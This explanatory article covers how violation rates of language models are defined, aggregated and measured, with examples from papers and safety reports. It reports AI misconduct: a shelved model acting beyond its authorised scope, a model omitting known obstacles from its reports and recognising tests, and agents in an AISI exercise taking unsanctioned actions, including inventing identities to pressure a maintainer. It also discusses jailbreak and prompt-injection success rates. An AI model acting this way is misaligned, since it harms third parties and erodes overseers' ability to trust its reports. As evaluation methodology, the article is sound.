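# Measuring how often language models violate specified preferences

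## What does a violation rate measure?

A language model can give different outputs to the same prompt, so it may meet a stated requirement (such as no insults, no personal data, or no action outside its task) in some outputs and break it in others. The violation rate is the probability that an output sampled for a prompt from a stated set breaks the requirement. How often a model breaks a requirement can determine whether it is released to the public. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

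In The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model missed the company's bar on scope and on how it told users about the work it had done. An earlier Reuters report, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, gives more detail on the scope problem: the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. "Sometimes" could describe a model that oversteps in one run out of fifty or one that oversteps in one run out of five thousand, and anyone who sets a bar for release has to tell them apart.

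### Prompts, sampling and the definition

A prompt is the text the model receives, such as a question, a document to continue, or instructions to an agent that can use tools. The model generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software then appends that token to the text and repeats the step. A different token early on can lead to a quite different text, so one answer without a violation is weak evidence that the next answer to the same prompt will also have none.

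Two common settings change the token probabilities before the model samples. Temperature divides every score by a constant T, so that a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1 have probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 0.7, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the software takes the most likely token every time. The other setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. If three tokens have probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third. If that token is the one that begins an insult, the insult cannot start at that point no matter how many outputs are sampled, so a rate measured at top-p 0.9 does not estimate the rate at top-p 1.

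Now let D be a distribution over prompts, x a prompt drawn from it, and y an output that the model produces for x under fixed sampling settings. Let v(x, y) equal 1 if y is a violation and 0 if it is not. Then:

violation rate = E[ v(x, y) ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from the model given x

E stands for the average over both draws. In practice, an evaluator draws n pairs of prompt and output and reports the share for which v is 1. The function v takes both the prompt and the output because the same output can be harmless after one prompt and a violation after another. For example, deleting a folder is within an agent's scope if the user asked for it, but can be a violation if the user didn't. For an agent, y is the whole record of what it did, not only its reply.

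The violation rate is also an average over prompts, so the mix of prompts can affect it as much as the model does. Suppose a model breaks the requirement on 0.1% of outputs to ordinary prompts and on 20% of outputs to provocative ones. The same model would have a violation rate of about 0.3% if 1% of the prompts were provocative, and about 10% if half of them were.

Four choices therefore determine the violation rate: the preference, the prompts, the sampling settings, and who or what decides v. Saying only that a model "is toxic 2% of the time" leaves all four unspecified, so a reader cannot tell what would count as evidence against the claim.

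### From a concept to a number

The preference and the method of deciding v are easy to confuse, because in a finished test the verdicts come only from the scorer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separate the two with a framework adapted from measurement theory in the social sciences. They wrote it for attack success rates, which give the share of harmful goals for which adversarial prompting yields an output judged to be a violation, but they hold that it also applies to other evaluations of generative AI.

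The framework starts from a background concept such as "harmless", which people use in many, often conflicting senses. In systematisation, evaluators pick one sense and write it down as a criterion, for instance that the output contains no insult or threat aimed at a person. They also state which prompts are of interest and under what conditions the test runs. In operationalisation, they build an instrument for that criterion: a specific list of prompts, a specific model configuration, and a scorer that returns a verdict on each output. In execution, they run the instrument and get a violation rate, such as 3%.

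OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the shelved model's predecessor, splits "alignment" (roughly, whether a system does what people intend) into parts, with separate sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. The first section includes tests of whether the model respects warnings, and the second includes tests with a broken search tool. Scope should be divided in the same way, because acting without permission and turning to an unsafe outside service are different faults, and a model could commit one often and the other never. A written criterion must also specify whether a broad instruction ("fix the build") gives permission for each step involved.

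Chouldechova and colleagues write s for the ideal criterion, a function that gives the right verdict on any output to any prompt. Where a company policy defines the violation, s is the verdict that experts would reach in applying the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues write J for the scorer, which they call a judge whether it is a human, a language model or a simple text search. Evaluators want to draw conclusions about s, but they don't have it while the test is running, so they use J in its place. Under the definition above, the violation rate is the average of v when v is s, while a test with an automatic scorer gives the flagged share, which is the average when v is J.

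The flagged share may differ from the violation rate because the scorer errs or the list of prompts is unrepresentative, which is measurement error. The criterion may also capture the concept poorly, which the framework treats as a conceptual gap. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this gap with a deliberately silly criterion, on which an output is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A text search can apply this criterion perfectly, so that J and s agree on every output, but the resulting rate provides no information about safety. Better scorers and larger samples reduce measurement error, but they don't fix a poor criterion.

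Real tests contain less obvious cases. The same paper reviews 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier evaluation, which were based partly on the usage policies of large AI companies. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without breaking any sensible reading of the policies. For the ten prompts on political activities, the paper rates a compliant answer as a clear violation of OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not a violation in two, and borderline in seven. A test that counts every answer to such prompts as a violation will report a high violation rate for a model that has done little wrong.

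Under the framework, two rates can also be meaningfully compared only if they have the same estimand, which is the quantity a measurement is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial, where nobody would accept that a new treatment is better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. A mismatch in any of the four choices can invalidate a comparison of violation rates in the same way, and confidence intervals around the rates do not correct for it.

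To test how much the sampling settings matter, the group drew 49 outputs for each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings, using two chat models from Meta's older Llama 2 family. The average share of single outputs that the scorer judged to be violations stayed near 0.2 across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to produce a violation, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes barely affect a rate that averages over single outputs, but they strongly affect a measure that counts a prompt as soon as any one of its outputs is a violation.

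### One complete measurement

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps to bring human preferences into pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to imitate large amounts of text. The usual practice was to let the model imitate everything and correct it afterwards. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which was tiny even then (GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters), so the values below don't describe current systems.

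Their most successful method was conditional training. A scorer rated each sentence or line of code in the training data, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it depending on whether its score cleared a threshold. The model still learned from the bad text, but it associated that text with the bad marker. To generate outputs, the researchers started the model off with the good marker.

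They specified three preferences. The first was to avoid toxic text, meaning comments rude or unreasonable enough that a reader might well quit the conversation. The score was the probability that a text is toxic, as estimated by Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments. The second was to avoid personal data, and the score was the number of detections per character by a program called Scrubadub. It uses fixed patterns to find things like email addresses and card numbers, and a separate component to recognise the names of people, places and organisations. The third was to write Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide, and the score was the number of breaches per character reported by the checking tool pycodestyle.

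The gap between criterion and scorer differs across the three cases. PEP 8 consists largely of formatting rules, many of which a program can check directly. The gap is wide for personal data. The stated concern was confidential information that identifies living people, but a scorer that counts place names can flag a sentence about the weather in Paris. Toxicity scores depend on a classifier trained to predict what people find offensive, and only human labels can show how well its predictions track s.

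In the main test, the researchers prompted each model with only the marker that opens a document, plus the "good" marker for conditional training. They sampled 4,096 outputs of 10 to 128 tokens from each model, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, and averaged the scores. The mean toxicity score was 0.0141 for the model with standard pretraining and 0.0011 for the model with conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. These are mean scores, not shares of outputs above a threshold, so 0.0141 does not mean that 1.41% of the outputs were toxic. The same scorers also supplied the training signal, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the drop.

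Scores for different preferences can also have different units. Conditional pretraining ended at 0.0013 on personal data, which is close to the 0.0011 for toxicity but means roughly one detection in every 770 characters. It is more useful to compare this score with another model's on the same scale. When the researchers pretrained a model in the standard way on half of the data and introduced the preference only for the other half, it scored 0.0018, or one detection in about 560 characters.

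An unprompted test shows what a model writes without a prompt, but few people use a model that way, so Korbak and colleagues added a test with adversarial prompts. A second language model proposed prompts meant to draw out each kind of violation, and over ten rounds the search favoured the prompts that had produced the worst scores. The researchers repeated this procedure ten times for each model and task. The table lists the four choices made for each test.

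| Choice | Unprompted test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | No toxic text; no personal data; code that follows PEP 8 | The same three |
| Prompts | The document-opening marker, plus the "good" marker for conditional training | A pool that grew over ten rounds, separately for each model under test |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, 10 to 128 tokens; 4,096 outputs | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, 10 to 64 tokens; 512 outputs per prompt |
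| What decides v | Detoxify, Scrubadub and pycodestyle, as average scores | The same, except that for code the tool scored prompt and output together |

After ten rounds, conditional training still beat standard pretraining on toxicity and personal data, by up to a factor of ten. But for every method that used preferences in pretraining, the average score kept rising with no clear plateau. The score after ten rounds therefore reflects how much searching was done and is not a worst case. It also differs in kind from the unprompted score, because each model faced prompts that the search had fitted to its own weaknesses. The models were attacked with the same amount of effort, but not with prompts from a common D.

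The results also varied by preference. One of the other methods, which trained the model to make the tokens of badly scored text less likely, was by far the most robust to adversarial prompts on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. Anyone who measured only toxicity would have concluded that it was the most robust method in the study.

### What a low rate leaves open

A low violation rate is evidence only about the specified preference, which may be the wrong one or only half of the right one. A model that gets the 0.0011 for toxicity could still routinely write polite falsehoods, because Detoxify does not score truth. GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case because staying within scope can conflict with persisting through obstacles. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle will hardly ever exceed its scope. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*,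 Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task meets friction, and said that the shelved model had done better than earlier ones on laziness. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, it had regressed on scope. A violation rate for scope can show how often a model oversteps, but not how to balance that against laziness.

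The rate also doesn't show what a model is aiming at, if it is aiming at anything. One agent might ask for permission everywhere because it was trained to, and another only when the situation looks like a test. Both would have v = 0 on the test prompts. This is a practical concern with OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out nearly two months after the company dropped its predecessor, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the new model's safety document, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

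Zvi concludes that equal scores indicate a decline, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. The quoted findings don't establish this, since a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it. But a test rate applies to real use only if the model treats a test prompt like any other prompt with the same content, and signs of evaluation awareness make that less certain.

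## How are many scored outputs combined into one number?

Suppose an evaluator draws k outputs for each of N prompts, and a scorer gives every output a value between 0 and 1, where higher is worse. That makes N × k scores, but a published evaluation usually gives only one or two numbers per model. Write t(i, j) for the score of output j to prompt i, and c for the threshold at which an output counts as a violation. Four summaries are common:

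- mean score = average of t(i, j) over all N × k outputs
- share above the threshold = share of all N × k outputs with t(i, j) ≥ c
- expected maximum score = average over prompts of the highest t(i, j) among the k outputs
- at-least-one-in-k rate = share of prompts whose highest t(i, j) is at least c

For example, a model might produce four outputs for each of two prompts. The outputs to one prompt score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and the outputs to the other all score 0.1. The mean score is 0.2 and the expected maximum score is 0.45. With a threshold of c = 0.5, 12.5% of outputs are above the threshold, and 50% of prompts have at least one such output among their four. A reader who mistakes the 50% for the share of bad outputs will overestimate that share by a factor of four.

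### Mean scores and thresholds

The mean score is guaranteed to equal the violation rate only if the scores are calibrated probabilities on the outputs being tested, meaning that 30% of the outputs scored 0.3 are violations, and likewise for every other score. The mean score among outputs with the same score then equals the share of violations among them, so the two are also equal over all outputs. Without calibration, they are equal only if scores that are too high happen to cancel out scores that are too low.

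For example, suppose 980 of 1,000 outputs score 0.02 and the other 20 score 0.9. The mean is 0.0376, and the share above 0.5 is 2%. If the scores are calibrated, about 38 outputs are violations, and more than half of those score below 0.5. If the 980 are all harmless and 18 of the other 20 are violations, the true rate is 1.8%, and the mean is more than twice as high. The scores are the same in both cases, so only human labels can show which case is true.

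Some current tests of agents report both summaries. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), four language-model judges rate the full record of each run from 0 to 5. Ratings of 0 to 2 cover safe, self-corrected and negligent behaviour, and ratings of 3 to 5 cover intentional violations. The primary measure is the share of runs rated 3 or more, and the mean rating is secondary. The paper's reasons are that a deployer wants to know whether the agent crossed into active misconduct, and that judges who disagree about whether a run is a 3 or a 4 still agree that the violation was intentional. However, the primary measure stays the same if every 3 becomes a 5. The mean would rise, but it treats five runs rated 1 the same as one run rated 5 and four rated 0.

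### The worst of 25 outputs

Later work took the expected maximum score and the at-least-one-in-k rate largely from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues. They cut 100,000 sentences from English web text in half and used the first halves as prompts. Because toxic sentences are rare, they drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of toxicity, which made the sample much more toxic than ordinary web text. About 22,000 of the resulting prompts were themselves toxic and about 77,000 were not. For each prompt, five models each wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, scored the text, with a toxicity threshold of 0.5.

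For non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum score of 0.52 and an at-least-one-in-25 rate of 0.50. For toxic prompts, the values were 0.75 and 0.87. The first measure is an average score and the second is a share of prompts, so the similarity between 0.52 and 0.50 is a coincidence, and neither value means that half of GPT-3's outputs were toxic.

Gehman and colleagues interpret a higher expected maximum as more toxic text in the worst case. But they also treat a Perspective score as a probability of toxicity, because its developers calibrated the classifier. A score of 0.9 would then mean that a text is more likely to be toxic than one with a score of 0.6, not that it is more toxic. The calibration also may not carry over to new kinds of text. The developers trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, and in a small human check, the classifier agreed with people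 less often on GPT-2's outputs than on web text.

The *Aya Model* paper (2024) points out that both measures also rise with k. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. For most of the five models, the expected maximum passed 0.9 within 1,000 outputs. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor to the 2020 test, uses 10 outputs per prompt of up to 512 tokens each, so its values are not comparable with those for 25 short continuations.

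The original study also has such a mismatch. It compares ways to make GPT-2 less toxic and reports the lowest at-least-one-in-25 rate on non-toxic prompts, 0.17, for PPLM, which steers the model while it writes. Further training on non-toxic text comes second, at 0.23. But PPLM was so slow that the researchers drew only 10 outputs per prompt for it, on a tenth of the prompts. A rate of 0.17 in 10 outputs corresponds to anything from 0.17 to 0.37 in 25, depending on how the risk is spread over the prompts, so further training may have been the better method.

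### One name for different measures

Gehman and colleagues called the at-least-one-in-k rate "toxicity probability", and *Aya Model* uses the term in the same sense. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) instead uses it for the mean toxicity score over multiple outputs, written as a percentage.

Zhang and colleagues' results do not fit that definition. For toxic prompts, Gemma 7B has an expected maximum of 0.84 and a toxicity probability of 98.41%. An average score of 0.9841 is impossible if the highest scores average only 0.84. The same contradiction appears in 8 of the 14 rows, including all seven for toxic prompts. All 14 rows are possible if toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one output above 0.5, or the share of all outputs above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues probably computed one of these and described it wrongly.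 Until someone checks the code, their 2.58% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on non-toxic prompts is not safe to compare with GPT-3's 0.50. The prompts also differ, which is a separate problem for the comparison.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out a similar problem with the term "Top-1" in tests with adversarial prompts. Suppose evaluators insert each harmful request into every one of a set of prompt templates. Some count a request as a success if any template works for it, and report the share of such requests. Others compute a success rate for each template and report the highest. If ten templates each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

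### How the risk is spread over prompts

Write p(x) for the probability that one output to prompt x is a violation. The violation rate is the average of p(x) over prompts. If the k outputs to a prompt are independent draws, the at-least-one-in-k rate is the average of another quantity:

at-least-one-in-k rate = E[ 1 − (1 − p(x))^k ], with x drawn from D

Two models can both violate a preference in 1% of outputs but differ in how often they do so on each prompt. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of a violation in each output on every prompt, while model B always violates the preference on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. With 25 outputs per prompt, model A produces at least one violation on 1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22% of prompts. Model B stays at 1%, because sampling more outputs doesn't produce violations on the prompts where it never fails.

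If a share r of all outputs are violations, the share of prompts with at least one violation in k outputs can range from r to 1 − (1 − r)^k. It is lowest when some prompts always produce violations and the rest never do, and highest when every prompt carries the same risk. GPT-3's rate of 50% in 25 outputs could therefore come from any share of toxic outputs between 2.7% and 50%. For GPT-2, the replication study *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4.2% of single outputs scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried that same risk, 66% of prompts would produce at least one such output in 25. Gehman and colleagues had found 48% for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, which is within the possible range, though the prompts in the two studies may differ.

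Tail measures describe the high end of p(x) directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define three quantities for n prompts drawn from D:

- worst-query risk = the highest p(x) among the n prompts
- behaviour frequency = the share of prompts in D with p(x) above a threshold τ
- aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x_1)) × … × (1 − p(x_n)), the chance of at least one violation when each of the n prompts gets one output

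The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n outputs is a violation. It differs from the at-least-one-in-k rate because each output answers a new prompt. Averaged over the draw of prompts, it is 1 − (1 − r)^n, where r is the violation rate. For a given n, it depends only on r, so it is the same for models A and B.

| Summary | Model A: 1% risk on every prompt | Model B: 1% of prompts always fail |
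|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 1% | 1% |
| At least one violation in 25 outputs to the same prompt | 22% | 1% |
| At least one violation in single outputs to 25 new prompts | 22% | 22% |
| Highest risk of any prompt in D | 1% | 100% |
| Share of prompts with a risk above 50% | 0% | 1% |

An evaluator who draws one output per prompt can't tell these models apart, however many prompts there are. The highest risk is also hard to find, because a test of 100 random prompts would miss every failing prompt of model B about 37% of the time.

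### Asking the same question again

People who want a harmful answer can resend their prompt, so this difference matters most in tests of misuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two methods for getting Llama 2 13B Chat to answer harmful prompts. The reported success rates were 0.89 for the first method and 0.31 for the second. In the first, Huang and colleagues drew 8 outputs under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 per prompt. A scorer picked the most promising output, and a classifier similar to the scorer judged it. In the second, they altered the prompt and drew a single output.

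A prompt with a 1% chance of success per output has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 could therefore come entirely from the number of attempts, so it doesn't show which method is more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeated sampling succeeds without any attack. They drew 50 outputs from Llama 2 7B Chat, at temperature 2.0, for each of the 160 unaltered prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 attack methods. At least one output succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% with one output per unaltered prompt. Their best attack had reached 88% on the same model, also taking the best of about 50 attempts, and most of their other attacks had stayed below 60%. The two groups used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but if an attack does not clearly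 beat repeated sampling, its success rate is not evidence that altering the prompts helps. The prompts also include the request for dating-app tips, so the 83% is a rate of judged compliance, not of policy violations.

Newer models show the same pattern with prompts that are more clearly harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models with safety training on 313 undisguised harmful questions. It compared one output, generated by always taking the most likely token, with 10,000 outputs sampled at temperature 1. A judge scored each output at one of five values from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

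| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one output | Questions with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie when one output is scored per question and are ten points apart at 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that the order of the two models changes after about 1,000 outputs per question, so a claim that one is safer than the other needs to state k, the number of outputs per question.

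High values of k also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 at random, it would flag at least one output for 63% of the questions even if the model never produced a harmful one. This judge flagged at least one output for only 17.9% of the questions with Olmo-3-7B, so it probably makes fewer random mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's outputs. Its error rate could still differ between models, so someone should read a sample of the flagged outputs before drawing conclusions from the 74.0% figure.

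### Outputs, conversations, runs and actions

So far we have counted violations per output, but they can also be counted per conversation, per agent run, or per action within a run. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of containing a violation, a conversation of ten replies would have a 9.6% chance of containing at least one. Both figures describe the same behaviour, but the per-conversation figure would rise if conversations got longer, even if the model stayed the same.

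A security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much the unit of counting matters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

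Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. Nineteen actions in 122 runs is an average of 0.16 per run, which is not a probability because one run can contain several such actions. Calculating the share of all actions would require the total number the agents took, including the harmless ones. That share would probably be tiny, since an agent can take many steps in one run.

The 8.2% also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. With a different mix of models, the same behaviour would have given a different overall rate.

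AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A confidence interval that treats the runs as independent would therefore be too narrow.

The 21% rate applies to a hard task under permissive conditions, so it would be wrong to apply it to ordinary use of Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

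The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting both whole-run results and violations at individual steps for agents, because they often go wrong mid-task in ways the final result does not reveal. For example, an agent might finish a task correctly after using a tool it had no permission to use. Counting violations at each step would catch this, but measuring only whether the run succeeded would not.

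### Matching the summary to the decision

A company that expects a million separate requests a day needs the violation rate on requests of that kind. Multiplying this rate by the number of requests gives the expected number of violations, so a rate of one in a million means an average of one violation a day. The aggregate risk, or the probability of at least one violation in a day, is then 63%.

For deliberate misuse, the at-least-one-in-k rate is more useful, with k set to the number of attempts a determined person could make before being blocked. A rate for 10,000 attempts is too pessimistic if the service suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests, but it may be realistic for a model that anyone can download and run. Engineers who want to repair a model need p(x) for individual prompts, because model B's failures may have a common cause they can fix, while model A's are spread across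 all prompts.

The mean score is useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts with the same scorer, because it can reveal a shift before any output crosses the threshold. It is a poor release criterion unless someone has checked that the scores are calibrated. The expected maximum score is appropriate when the scorer measures how bad an output is and the worst of k outputs is what matters. The at-least-one-in-k rate is easier to interpret when the score measures only how likely an output is to be a violation.

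None of the rates distinguishes a minor violation from a serious one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) handles this with a severity weight between 0 and 1 for each violation. A task with several violations gets the weight of the worst one, and then:

risk = (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight among those tasks)

Suppose one agent reads a file outside its folder in 10% of tasks, with weight 0.1, and another deletes a database in 1% of tasks, with weight 1. Both have a risk of 0.01, but few companies would be indifferent between them. The formula is an identity, as the paper notes, but the weights are a value judgement, and with these weights ten stray file reads count the same as one deleted database. Someone who thinks deleting a database is as bad as a thousand stray file reads would rank the second agent far worse on the same data. The paper also reports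 frequency and severity as separate scores, so that the many tasks without a violation don't dilute the severity score. A company can set a separate limit on the share of runs that contain a harm nobody would trade against minor ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* calls this share the catastrophic event rate.

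## Which prompts should the rate be measured on?

A violation rate is an average over a distribution of prompts, D, so what it measures depends on which D evaluators choose. They can let the model write without a prompt, use a fixed test set, search for prompts that make the model fail, have a program play the user in a longer conversation, or take prompts from real use.

| Source of prompts | Question it answers | Main weakness |
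|---|---|---|
| No prompt | What does the model write by default? | Hardly anyone uses a chat model this way |
| Curated test set | How does the model handle requests that the designers thought of? | The designers choose the mix |
| Adversarial search | How hard is it to make the model fail? | The result depends on the effort spent |
| Automated conversations | Does the model keep to the preference as a conversation develops? | Simulated users may not act like real ones |
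| Real use | How often do violations happen in practice? | Rare and new kinds of misuse may be missing |

An adversarial search has no natural stopping point, so its result should be reported with the amount of effort spent. OpenAI gives two results for GPT-6 Astra on indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to redirect an agent. OpenAI's automated attacks succeeded in 0.21% of cases. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for adversarial testing, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios. Fifteen independent attempts with an average success rate of 0.21% would succeed at least once in at most 3.1% of scenarios, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole gap, and Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist.

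Conversations can expose problems that single prompts miss. In some of OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, the model has to infer the user's intent from the whole exchange because no single message reveals it. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like its predecessor in multi-turn conversations, but that its replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. The drawback of using conversations is that each reply influences what the simulated user writes next, so two models given the same opening message may then get different prompts.

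### Test sets built from past failures

Prompts from real use may not be a representative sample of it. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, using conversations that represent difficult examples from its users' traffic. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It gives the same warning about its test of factual errors, which uses conversations that users had flagged as containing such errors.

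This way of choosing prompts can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each always fail on a particular 5% of all prompts, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. If the developer builds a test set from the old model's failures, the old model fails on 100% of it and the new model on 5%. The new model looks twenty times safer, even though both models fail on the same share of all prompts.

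OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its fixed set of adversarial prompts. Attacker models wrote those prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to refuse less often than Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. That helps rule out that Astra only learned to recognise one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage for the older models. A fairer test would use prompts selected without regard to their effect on any of the models being compared.

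### Combining rates from different sources

If evaluators know how common each group of prompts is in real use, they can estimate the overall rate by weighting the groups:

rate in use = sum over groups of (group's share of real use) × (violation rate within the group)

In the example below, a test set has equal numbers of ordinary, sensitive and adversarial prompts, while real users send mostly ordinary ones.

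| Group | Share of test | Share of real use | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.3% | 98.9% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Sensitive | 33.3% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Adversarial | 33.3% | 0.1% | 30% | 10% |
| **Average over the test** | | | **10.3%** | **4.0%** |
| **Weighted by real use** | | | **0.050%** | **0.079%** |

Model D looks much safer on the test, but model C would commit fewer violations in use. If adversarial prompts rose above about 0.25% of real use, replacing ordinary prompts, model D would commit fewer. Each model's violation rate within each group of prompts is the same throughout, so which model is safer depends entirely on who will use it and for what.

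Test sets often contain such weights without anyone having chosen them. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo et al., 2025) describes how GovTech Singapore, a government agency, tested two public chatbots. The agency wrote 1,600 basic prompts, then inserted them into attack templates to produce another 33,600. In a pooled score, the altered prompts would carry 95% of the weight because templates are easy to apply. The agency kept the basic and altered prompts separate, which also let it see how much the alterations changed the score.

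Reweighting works only if the prompts within each group resemble the ones that users send. If the adversarial group consists of prompts that a developer collected from past failures, the measured rate for that group will be too high, and correct weights won't fix it. Prompts from an adversarial search are even harder to include, because nobody knows how often a user would write them. It is better to report the search result separately, with the number of attempts.

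### Harmless questions in a harmful set

The rate should also be measured on prompts that would clearly violate the policy if answered. In the 160-prompt set that Chouldechova and colleagues audited, only one of the ten prompts on political activities meets this standard under OpenAI's policy. A model could refuse that prompt, answer the other nine, and get a 90% violation rate in this category without clearly breaking the policy.

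Chu and colleagues, who wrote the set, reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading. They became suspicious because models often answered the prompts without any attack. With one output per unaltered prompt, the overall success rate ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and in categories such as adult content it reached 80% to 94%. One adult-content prompt asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and a high rate on a prompt like that mostly means that models answer ordinary questions.

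The audit also weakens comparisons between categories. Even if every prompt were truly harmful, the prompts on one topic might be much easier to refuse than those on another. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginners' test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They make an exception for prompts that reflect what users send. In that case, a higher rate for crime than for adult content would show that the model more often complies with harmful requests about crime in practice, though not that it is inherently weaker on crime.

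Which prompts are harmful can also depend on the product. Goh and colleagues would not test a biology tutor on medical questions the way they would test other chatbots, because the tutor is supposed to answer them. A company might want its refund chatbot to decline to discuss self-harm even if the reply would be safe and kind. So a public test set can be accurate for a general assistant but wrong for both of these products.

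### Counting wrongful refusals

A model that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero on any test of harmful requests. Evaluators therefore need a second rate, measured on harmless requests:

wrongful refusal rate = share of harmless requests that the model refuses

A model that refuses every prompt has a violation rate of 0% and a wrongful refusal rate of 100%. Mislabelled prompts distort the violation rate. If a harmless question is in the harmful set, answering it counts as a violation and refusing it counts as safe behaviour.

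The harmless requests have to be difficult too, since almost any model will answer an obviously harmless one. XSTest, a 2023 test set by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (for example, asking how to "kill" a computer process) and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models likewise paired a violation rate with a false refusal rate.

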